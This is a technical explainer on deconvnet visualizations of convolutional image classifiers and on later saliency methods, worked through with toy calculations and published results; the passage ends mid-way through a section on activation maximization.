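# Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet visualizations of convolutional networks

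## How a deconvnet turns an activation into a picture

A deconvnet, short for deconvolutional network, shows what one part of an image classifier responds to. It starts from a single number that a trained network computed from a photograph and works backwards through the layers to produce a picture in pixels. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University brought it to wide attention in November 2013 with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which applied it to a convolutional neural network, or convnet, that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A revised version of the paper appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2014.

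In 2012, a convnet by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues reached an error rate of 16.4% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 26.1% for the runner-up, but nobody had a clear explanation of why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus wanted one because, they argued, building better models without it came down to trial and error. Other researchers later questioned whether the deconvnet's pictures describe the unit under study or mostly reproduce the input photograph, and much of that debate depends on small details of the backward pass.

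### What a convnet layer computes

Each layer of a convnet begins by filtering its input with small grids of learned weights, called filters. The layer slides each filter across the input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of numbers is that filter's feature map. A unit is one element of a layer, and its activation is its output for a given image. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe the filter as a template and the feature map as a measure of how well each part of the image matches it.

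The layer then applies a ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Many layers finish with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Pooling shrinks the feature map and makes later layers less sensitive to the exact position of an edge or a corner.

The network in the 2013 paper takes a 224-by-224 colour image and has five such layers, with pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5. Some layers also normalize contrast across feature maps. Two fully connected layers and a final classifier follow.

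A first-layer filter in this network has 7 by 7 weights in each of three planes, one each for red, green and blue, so it can be printed as a small colour picture. A second-layer filter has a plane for each of the 96 first-layer feature maps, and those planes don't correspond to colours. In 2013, researchers could already study higher layers by using optimization to search for an image that excites a unit, or by printing the dataset patches that excite it most. Zeiler and Fergus objected in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that the search needs careful initialization and doesn't show which variations of a pattern still excite the unit. A raw patch doesn't separate the structure that excites the unit from everything around it.

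### From a learning method to a probe

Deconvnets began as a way to learn from images without labels. In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, modelled each colour channel $y_c$ of an image as a sum of feature maps $z_k$ convolved with filters $f_{k,c}$. Their method looks for feature maps that rebuild the image while staying mostly zero, by minimizing

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_c \Big\| \sum_k z_k * f_{k,c} - y_c \Big\|^2 + \sum_k |z_k|^p$$

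where $p$ is usually 1 and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. This model has no shortcut from image to feature maps. For every new image the computer must solve a deconvolution problem, much as in image deblurring, so the name fitted.

The 2010 model had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) added it in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, along with switches, the feature that matters most for the later pictures. Switches store the position of each maximum during pooling. On the way back down, unpooling puts each value at its stored position and fills the rest of the region with zeros. They could then project one strong activation in the fourth layer to pixels.

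In their January 2013 paper on stochastic pooling, Zeiler and Fergus used the same machinery to visualize a convnet they had trained with labels. The November paper is mainly about this use. Its deconvnet is not trained; it uses the convnet's filters and serves only as a probe.

### The procedure

1. Run an image forward through the convnet and store the switches at every max pooling step.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
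3. Unpool, if the layer has pooling: place each value at the position its switch recorded, with zeros elsewhere.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU to the result.
5. Filter: apply the transposed version of the layer's own filters, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. This gives a signal in the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

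A one-dimensional toy network illustrates these steps. Its input is an image of five pixels, (3, 1, 2, 0, 1), and its one filter, (1, −1), subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it. Filtering gives (2, −1, 2, −1), and the ReLU turns this into (2, 0, 2, 0). Max pooling in pairs gives (2, 2), with switches at positions 1 and 3. A second-layer unit with weights (−0.5, 1) then has activation −1 + 2 = 1.

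The deconvnet starts from that 1 and works back toward the pixels. Multiplying the 1 by the unit's weights gives (−0.5, 1). Unpooling puts those values at positions 1 and 3, giving (−0.5, 0, 1, 0). The ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, leaving (0, 0, 1, 0). The transposed filter then places one copy of (1, −1) starting at the third pixel, so the finished picture is (0, 0, 1, −1, 0).

### How much the switches contribute

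Suppose the toy image is (0, 3, 1, 2, 0) instead. The pooled values are again (2, 2) and the unit's activation is again 1, but the switches are now at positions 2 and 4. Although the unit is unchanged, the deconvnet now returns (0, 0, 0, 1, −1), the same pattern one pixel further right.

In both the toy network and the real one, the photograph affects the backward pass only through the switches and the size of the starting activation, which only scales the picture. The filters determine the rest. Still, the switches can change the picture a lot. In the 2011 model, Zeiler and colleagues started from the same fourth-layer feature map for several different images and got quite different reconstructions. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) noted in *Striving for Simplicity* that because the deconvnet uses switches from a forward pass, it depends on an image and does not directly visualize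 learned features.

In an early demonstration in their stochastic pooling paper, Zeiler and Fergus projected the third-layer activations for a photograph of a horse back to pixels. With max pooling, the projection recovered many of the horse's edges. With average pooling, which has no maximum to locate, the result had no discernible structure. A third network, which picks positions at random but favours strong activations, produced pictures like the max pooling one with small local distortions. When they drew the positions uniformly at random instead, almost all the structure disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers. This is one photograph judged by eye, and they projected whole feature maps, not single activations. But it suggests that a good part of what a viewer recognizes in such a picture comes from the stored positions.

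Springenberg and colleagues trained a convnet with no pooling, and hence no switches, so they could run the deconvnet without a photograph. It produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognizable structure for higher ones. They argue that a higher unit responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single image can represent them all, and a particular photograph is needed to determine which arrangement to draw.

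### Why the transposed filter is not an inverse

The transposed filter places a copy of the filter's pattern at each position, scaled by the signal there, and adds the copies where they overlap. The result shows which pattern the filter responds to and where, but it does not recover the original pixel values, as the name "deconvnet" might suggest. In the toy network, applying the transposed filter to the full filter output (2, −1, 2, −1) gives (2, −3, 3, −3, 1), while the original pixels were (3, 1, 2, 0, 1).

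An exact inverse often doesn't exist. Adding 1 to every pixel of the toy image leaves the filter's output unchanged, since each output is a difference between neighbours, so no procedure could tell the two images apart from that output alone. In *Understanding learned CNN features through Filter Decoding with Substitution*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2015) explain why two general methods of inverting a filter can fail. Division in the frequency domain fails wherever the filter's frequency response is zero, and writing the convolution as a system of linear equations fails when the system has no solution. They call the transposed filter a rough approximation. Zeiler and Fergus seem to have become more careful on this point too. In the 2013 text they describe the transposed filters as a way to "invert" the filtering, and in the ECCV text they change this to "approximately invert".

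Shi, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?*, trace the term "deconvolution layer" to Zeiler's papers and say that it became widely adopted after the visualization paper succeeded. Engineers now mostly use it to mean a learned upsampling step without switches, which Shi and colleagues treat as a distinct operation. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) advises against the term, on the grounds that deconvolution means the mathematical inverse of convolution, and recommends "transposed convolution". *Reverse Convolution and Its Applications to Image Restoration* (2025) notes that transposed convolution does not truly reverse a convolution, and that the popular software library PyTorch has no native operation that does.

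The backward pass starts from a real photograph and always returns the same picture for a given photograph and unit, so the picture isn't a sample from a generative model. The 2010 deconvnet was generative and could synthesize new images from randomly drawn feature maps, but the 2013 convnet learned only to map images to labels and has no distribution over images to sample from. A dog's face in a deconvnet picture therefore comes from one photograph in which the unit was active, not from a general image of a dog stored in the network.

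### The rule at the ReLU

The most consequential choice concerns the ReLU, and a comparison with ordinary gradients makes it visible. The gradient of a unit's activation gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly. A computer finds it by backpropagation, which also passes a signal down through the layers. A month after the deconvnet paper, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared the two methods step by step. At a filtering step both use the flipped filter. At a max pooling step both send the signal to the position of the maximum. They part only at the ReLU. Write $X$ for the value that entered the ReLU on the way up and $R$ for the signal arriving from above on the way down. Then

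$$\text{gradient: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0) \qquad\qquad \text{deconvnet: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient passes a signal where the forward input was positive, whatever the signal's sign. The deconvnet passes it where the signal itself is positive, whatever happened on the way up.

| Step down in the toy network | Deconvnet | Gradient |
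|---|---|---|
| After the second-layer weights | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| After unpooling | (−0.5, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 1, 0) |
| After the ReLU rule | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 1, 0) |
| Picture in pixels | (0, 0, 1, −1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5, 1, −1, 0) |

The gradient and deconvnet pictures differ in the first two pixels. Brightness drops there from 3 to 1 in the toy image, and the second-layer unit has a negative weight on such drops, so this part of the image lowered the unit's activation. The gradient picture shows this effect, but the deconvnet picture omits it. Multiplying the gradient picture by the image pixel by pixel and adding the results gives −1.5 + 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 1, which is exactly the unit's activation because the toy network has no bias terms. The same calculation with the deconvnet picture gives 2. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing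 Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the deconvnet's rule as finding the pixels with a beneficial effect on the unit.

The rule has a second effect in layers without pooling. Suppose the toy network had no pooling and its upper unit had weights (0, 0.5, 1, 0). On the original image, the second first-layer unit has an input of −1, so it is off and contributes nothing. The gradient is blocked at that unit, but the deconvnet lets the 0.5 through because it is positive, and so draws the pattern of a unit that was inactive on this image. The same can happen in layers 3 and 4 of the real network, which have no pooling.

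Zeiler and Fergus justified their rule by consistency. Feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of one should be non-negative too. In the ECCV version, they added a comparison with backpropagation that is missing from the method section of the 2013 version. They describe the procedure as similar to backpropagating a single strong activation, except that it applies the ReLU independently and skips contrast normalization. They report in a footnote that they had also tried the mask from the forward pass, but the pictures were "significantly less clear". This is a reason to prefer the deconvnet's rule for making legible pictures, but it isn't evidence that the clearer pictures are more accurate, and the footnote gives no measurement. Springenberg and colleagues soon combined both masks in a method called guided backpropagation.

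In the ECCV version, Zeiler and Fergus also acknowledge that the method shows only one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. Adding separate pictures together wouldn't show the joint activity either, because the deconvnet applies a ReLU on the way down. Suppose one unit sends −0.5 to a position in the layer below and another sends +0.5. If they are projected together, they cancel and nothing appears, but if they are projected separately, the ReLU removes the −0.5 and the +0.5 still produces its full pattern. The 2011 model did not have this problem, because with the switches fixed its path down to the pixels was linear, so the picture of several activations was the sum of their separate pictures.

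## What Zeiler and Fergus found by looking and by intervening

A deconvnet draws one activation at a time, so Zeiler and Fergus had to choose which activations to draw. Much of what they reported about the network comes from picking strong activations and looking at the pictures. In other experiments, they changed the network's design or part of a photograph and measured the effect. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and the paper sometimes fails to distinguish between them.

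### The nine strongest activations

For each feature map they displayed, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and projected each one separately to pixels. They printed the nine projections in a grid, beside a matching grid of the image patches that had produced the activations. What the projections share suggests what the feature map responds to, and their differences suggest what variation it tolerates. The paper shows a random subset of the maps in layers 2 to 5.

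The visualizations get more complex in higher layers. Layer 2 shows corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 shows textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text. Many layer 4 feature maps seem tied to particular classes, with dog faces in one and birds' legs in another. Layer 5 shows whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. Zeiler and Fergus also point out that the projections exaggerate some parts of an image, such as dogs' eyes and noses. People assigned all of these labels by looking at the grids of visualizations.

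The strongest example for the method is a feature map in layer 5. The nine image patches that activate it most seem to have little in common, because their foreground objects differ. The projections show the grass behind those objects instead of the objects themselves. The patches alone would probably not have led anyone to suspect grass. That the map responds to grass is still a hypothesis. Editing the grass out of a photograph and measuring the activation again would test it, but the paper reports no such test.

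Zeiler (2014) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, that the pictures from layers 4 and 5 contain little of the background because the background is irrelevant to predicting the class. The grass map is an exception. More importantly, a deconvnet that starts in layer 5 uses only the filters of layer 5 and below, not the weights that turn layer 5 activations into a class. What its pictures include or leave out therefore can't show how much any part of the scene matters to the final answer.

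The nine photographs shown for a feature map, out of 50,000, also represent only the extreme end of its range. A map whose nine strongest patches all contain dogs may respond almost as strongly to many other things, and the grid would look the same. Later researchers measured how selective individual units are.

Zeiler and Fergus also tracked how features developed during training. At eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), they took each feature map's strongest activation across all the training images and projected it back to pixels. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. The two concluded that a network like this needs to train until fully converged, and trained theirs for 70 epochs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

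Some of these sequences jump abruptly from one picture to the next. Zeiler and Fergus explain that this happens when a different photograph starts to produce the strongest activation. A small change in the weights could reorder two photographs that were nearly tied, so a sudden change in the picture doesn't imply a sudden change in the feature.

### Repairing Krizhevsky's network

The debugging case is the paper's main evidence that the visualizations are useful. Zeiler and Fergus first retrained Krizhevsky's 2012 network from its published description. The network's five guesses missed the correct label for 18.1% of validation images. This top-5 error was within 0.1 percentage points of the published figure. They then looked at the network's first two layers and saw two problems.

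The first-layer filters, which were 11 by 11 pixels, picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The deconvnet pictures of the second layer contained aliasing artifacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves between one position and the next. Krizhevsky's first layer had a stride of 4, so it sampled the image only at every fourth pixel in each direction. Aliasing happens when a pattern varies too quickly for the spacing of the samples and shows up in them as a coarser pattern that isn't in the image, like the wavy bands on a striped shirt on television.

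Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to 2. The new second-layer pictures were cleaner and free of the artifacts, and the first layer had fewer "dead" features. Top-5 error fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, and top-1 error, which counts only the network's first guess, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

For this diagnosis, Zeiler and Fergus needed the deconvnet only to see the aliasing in layer 2. First-layer filters can be printed directly, and the missing mid frequencies were visible that way. They could also see that a few first-layer filters grew during training until they dominated the rest. They fixed this by scaling back any filter above a fixed size, which they describe as crucial.

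The experiment also doesn't show which change helped, because Zeiler and Fergus tested the smaller filters and shorter stride together, along with at least one other change. They report a stride of 2 in the new network's second layer, while the diagram of the older design in Zeiler's thesis shows a stride of 1. The larger stride compensates for the finer sampling in the first layer, so layer 3 still receives a 13-by-13 grid. The new network also has full connections in layers 3 to 5, some of which Krizhevsky left out when he split his network across two graphics cards.

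Zeiler's thesis contains a more telling comparison. He kept the 11-by-11 filters and the stride of 4, which he and Fergus blame in the paper, and instead widened layers 3, 4 and 5 from 384, 384 and 256 feature maps to 512, 1,024 and 512. This reduced the error by about as much as changing the filters and stride did.

| Network (single convnet) | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|
| Retrained copy of Krizhevsky's network | 18.1% |
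| 7-by-7 filters, stride 2 | 16.5% |
| 11-by-11 filters, stride 4, wider layers 3–5 | 16.4% |
| 7-by-7 filters, stride 2, wider layers 3–5 | 16.0% |

Redesigning the first layers gained 1.6 points and using wider layers gained 1.7, but doing both gained only 2.1. The aliasing diagnosis could still be right, but a similar improvement was possible without looking at layer 2, and the older design reached 16.4% error despite the aliasing. Each figure seems to come from a single trained network, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

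Even an experiment that changed only the stride would not have shown that the pictures are faithful. A shorter stride gives the first layer four times as many positions, 110 by 110 instead of 55 by 55, and the extra detail might help whatever the cause of the artifacts. A rough or partly misleading picture can still prompt a good design change. The pictures deserve some credit for suggesting the new network, but its lower error shows only that it classifies better, not that the pictures correctly depict what a unit responds to.

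Removing layers from the copy of Krizhevsky's network showed that depth mattered more than any one part. Error rose to 22.1% without layers 3 and 4, to 22.4% without layers 6 and 7, and to 50.1% without all four. The learned features also transferred to other datasets. With a new classifier trained on top, they reached 74.2% accuracy on Caltech-256, an object recognition benchmark where the best earlier result was 55.2%.

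### Which network won ImageNet 2013

The official results of the 2013 ImageNet challenge differ from the many accounts that say the network in this paper won. For example, lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur (2018) call "ZF Net" the winner and credit it to Zeiler and Fergus, and slides from Georgia Tech list both men among the challenge's winners.

ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists Zeiler on two teams. Clarifai, a company whose only listed team member was Zeiler, won the classification task. Its error was 11.7% using the supplied training data and 11.2% with an additional network trained on 5,000 categories. Zeiler and Fergus entered together from New York University as ZF and placed third among the teams with 13.5%, behind the National University of Singapore at 13.0%. Clarifai's best single network, at 12.5%, also beat ZF's combination of five.

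The best result in the paper itself, a test error of 14.8% from a combination of six convnets, ranks lower still. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' overview, reports that the dataset did not change between 2012 and 2014, so the figures can be compared. In the ECCV version, Zeiler and Fergus describe their model as "some way short of the winner" and cite Clarifai.

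The mistake is understandable, because the deconvnet did play a part in the winning entry. Both teams told the organizers that deconvnet pictures had helped them choose their architectures. But Clarifai didn't say in its description which design decisions the pictures led to. Its entry also relied on familiar techniques such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and averaging several networks, so the win doesn't show how much the pictures contributed.

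### Changing the photograph

The remaining experiments alter the input rather than the network. In the 2013 version, Zeiler and Fergus shifted, enlarged and rotated five photographs and measured how much the feature vectors changed. Small changes to the image had a dramatic effect in layer 1 and much less in layer 7. The classifier's output was stable when they shifted or enlarged the image, but generally not when they rotated it, except for an entertainment centre, which has rotational symmetry. These results support the idea that higher layers tolerate more variation, and they don't depend on the deconvnet. But they apply to whole layers, so they can't confirm what any one grid of nine pictures appears to show.

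The occlusion test bears more directly on whether the deconvnet pictures are right. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph, and at each position they recorded the total activation of one layer 5 feature map, the probability of the correct class, and the most probable class. For each photograph, they used the feature map that responded most strongly when nothing was covered, and they also drew its deconvnet picture.

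For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the visualization of the most strongly activated feature map showed the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduced that map's activation and sharply lowered the probability the network assigned to "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but left a ball visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

Zeiler and Fergus took the drop in activation as validation of the picture, and by extension of all the others in the paper. In the ECCV version they repeat this argument in the description of the method, where they call the pictures "accurate representations" of the pattern that stimulates a feature map. The test does support a narrower claim, that the feature map depends on the part of the photograph where the picture has content. If covering the face had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the picture.

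But agreement about location is a weak test of a picture that also shows edges, textures and eyes. A plain crop of the dog's face would have passed too. The grey square removes everything beneath it, including whatever the deconvnet left out, so the result can't show whether the activation depended on the structure in the picture or on something else in the patch. The square also adds a flat grey area with sharp borders, which could itself affect the activation. The paper gives three examples, judged by eye, and doesn't measure how well the pictures and the occlusion maps overlap. Later methods used occlusion more systematically.

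The other two examples in the paper are more informative about the classifier. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest layer 5 map responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a photograph of an Afghan hound with several other things in view, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. In the thesis, Zeiler adds an ambulance example and reports that the strongest map responded to the front wheel, while the output depended on many parts of the vehicle.

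In three of the four published examples, the strongest feature was a poor guide to what the classifier relied on. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, 256 of them in layer 5. A strong activation may carry little weight in the layers above. Explaining the "car wheel" answer with a deconvnet picture of the strongest feature would have wrongly suggested that the network relied mostly on the text.

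Zeiler and Fergus used this test to answer a broader question, whether the network recognizes the object or just its surroundings. The probability falls when the square covers the object, which is good evidence that the network uses the object in these photographs. It may also use the surroundings, and none of the examples involves the grass map.

### Five dogs with one eye covered

The 2013 version contains one more intervention, which Zeiler and Fergus dropped from the ECCV paper. They tested whether the network treats an eye in one photograph as corresponding to an eye in another, although nothing in its design explicitly matches parts. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye.

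For photograph $i$ and layer $l$, let $x_i^l$ be the features of the original and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ those of the masked version. The change is $\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$. The authors kept only the sign of each entry, so that the result records whether masking lowered a feature or raised it, and compared the signs between every pair of dogs:

$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

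Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two lists differ. A low score means that masking the part changed the features in much the same way in all five dogs. Zeiler and Fergus report the scores as averages:

| Layer | Random part masked | Nose masked | Left eye masked | Right eye masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
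| 7 | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

In layer 5, masking an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect than masking a random part of the dog. The difference is clear for the eyes, but the ranges for the nose and the random part overlap. Zeiler and Fergus interpret this result as a sign that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7 the difference almost disappears, and they suggest this may be because the upper layers are distinguishing between breeds.

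In the thesis, Zeiler also explains the layer 7 result by noting that layer 5 features still have positions in the image, while layer 7 features don't. This suggests a simpler explanation of the layer 5 scores. Dogs that face the camera tend to have their eyes in roughly the same place, so masking the left eye would disturb roughly the same positions in every feature map. If the random masks fell in different places from dog to dog, they would disturb different positions and score worse, even if the network didn't represent eyes at all. Masking the same arbitrary spot in all five photographs would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

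## The saliency and feature visualization methods that followed

Guided backpropagation modifies the deconvnet's rule at the ReLU, and a family of masking methods developed from the occlusion test, which covers part of the image with a grey square. Gradient saliency maps and activation maximization serve similar purposes but have separate origins.

### Changing the backward pass

Simonyan and colleagues arrived at gradients by way of a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. A convnet's score $S_c$ for class $c$ is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

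$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A gradient saliency map shows the size of $w$ at each pixel, using the largest value among the three colour channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique from 2010, so the method did not come from the deconvnet, although their paper analyses the two together. They considered their method more general because it can start from any layer, including the class scores.

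Keeping only the size of the gradient discards its sign. In the toy network, the gradient picture (−0.5, 0.5, 1, −1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 0), which no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the activation.

Springenberg and colleagues did start from the deconvnet, and changed it because it failed on the higher layers of their network without pooling. That network's top-1 error on ImageNet was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% of Krizhevsky's, so the deconvnet's need for switches had become a practical limitation. Guided backpropagation applies the gradient's mask and the deconvnet's mask together. With $X$ and $R$ as in the two earlier rules, it passes down

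$$\text{guided backpropagation: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}(X > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$$

| Forward input $X$ | Backward signal $R$ | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | $R$ | $R$ | $R$ |
| Positive | Negative | $R$ | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | $R$ | 0 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward mask matters most in layers without pooling. When the toy network has no pooling, the deconvnet produces (0, 0.5, 0.5, −1, 0), which includes the pattern of the inactive unit. Guided backpropagation leaves that pattern out and produces (0, 0, 1, −1, 0). Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs replaces the switches as a source of information about the photograph.

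To compare the methods with switches, Springenberg et al. replaced the network's strides with max pooling after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They also tried a network trained with pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures. They describe its reconstructions as "significantly more accurate", but they judged a few pictures by eye, which shows only that the pictures are clearer. Later researchers found that guided backpropagation can produce much the same picture when the trained weights are replaced with random ones.

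It also does a poor job of separating classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided backpropagation pictures for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. Their own method works at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps still have positions. It weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ positions, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

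$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM generalizes class activation mapping, an earlier method that works only on networks with a particular final layer. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, 14 by 14 in the networks used in the paper. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging this map and multiplying it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation picture. The paper reports that using the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation produced artifacts. In the combined picture, Grad-CAM determines which regions are visible, and guided backpropagation supplies the details inside them, such as stripes and ears, along with any faults it has.

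Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers such pictures, made from photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each picture depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation, which produced the cleanest pictures. Guessing would give about 50%.

The Grad-CAM paper also used the occlusion test as a reference for faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Both Grad-CAM methods agreed with occlusion better than guided backpropagation did, but all three correlations were weak.

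Grad-CAM helped find a fault in training data. A network trained to tell doctors from nurses was right on 82% of a separate test set, and the maps showed it relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%. This is stronger evidence for Grad-CAM than the aliasing repair was for the deconvnet, because the maps suggested a specific cause that they could check by counting the photographs.

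### From a grey square to learned masks

A sliding square can miss important evidence because it has a fixed size and shape and covers only one place at a time. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering either one leaves the other visible, so the probability of "dog" may hardly change wherever the square goes. The occlusion map would then suggest that neither dog matters.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimizer choose what to cover. Their mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it by blurring, adding noise or substituting a constant colour. Write $\Phi(x_0; m)$ for the altered image and $f_c$ for the score of class $c$. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the score:

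$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

Because all the pixels change together, the mask can cover both dogs in the photograph. The goal of a matching "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high. This region can differ from the deletion mask, because one dog may be enough to keep the score high, but lowering the score would require masking both.

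Optimization can also produce a mask that fools the network instead of removing evidence, a problem the grey square mostly avoids. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artifacts to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi discourage this by learning a coarse mask, enlarging it smoothly, penalizing abrupt changes and shifting the image slightly at random during optimization. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places many such methods in one framework, describes these measures as key to producing visually compelling explanations. The result is therefore legible partly because of how the method is designed, as with the deconvnet's ReLU.

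Still, anyone can check a mask by applying it to the image and seeing how the score changes. For a photograph of a truck, a backward-pass method highlighted the rear bumper. Covering the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a region based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

The size of a learned mask depends on $\lambda$, which has no natural value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the need to choose $\lambda$ by fixing the mask's area and searching for the region of that size that best preserves the score. They repeated the search for several areas and reported the smallest one that reached the score of the whole image. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole image.

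Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced optimization with random sampling. RISE makes thousands of random masks from 7-by-7 grids, enlarges them smoothly and runs the network on each masked image. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $I$ is the image and $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. RISE needs only the network's outputs, like the grey square but unlike the learned mask. It also tests many combinations of regions. However, it takes 4,000 to 8,000 runs of the network for each image, and the maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

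Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding 64-by-64 window by deleting pixels in the order of importance each method assigned and averaging the probability of the class as the pixels disappeared. A lower average is better because it means the important pixels went first. On ResNet-50, a widely used convnet, RISE scored 0.108 and the window 0.142. The reverse test adds pixels to a blurred image, and a higher score is better. RISE scored 0.727 and the window 0.662. As with the grey square, altering the image can itself affect the result. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, still covers RISE.

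The "pointing game" compares masks and backward passes directly. It counts how often the highest point of a map falls on the named object. Fong and colleagues ran it on 4,952 photographs with two convnets:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Deconvnet | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9% | 77.2% |
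| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Fixed-area masks | 88.0% | 88.9% |

In the pointing game, the deconvnet did slightly worse than always pointing at the centre. Its score depends on the implementation, and Petsiuk and colleagues list both 75.5% and 73.0% from earlier published work. The game also measures how well a method locates a class, while Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet on single activations in convolutional layers. A high score shows that a map agrees with human annotators, not that it reflects what the network used. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network might recognize a car by the road, and the pointing game would penalize a map that correctly showed this.

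### Synthetic images and top-activating examples

These methods all explain a response to one photograph, whereas activation maximization shows what a unit responds to in general. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced it four years before the deconvnet paper, and it is the optimization approach that Zeiler and Fergus criticized. It starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to class scores, with a penalty on large pixel values.

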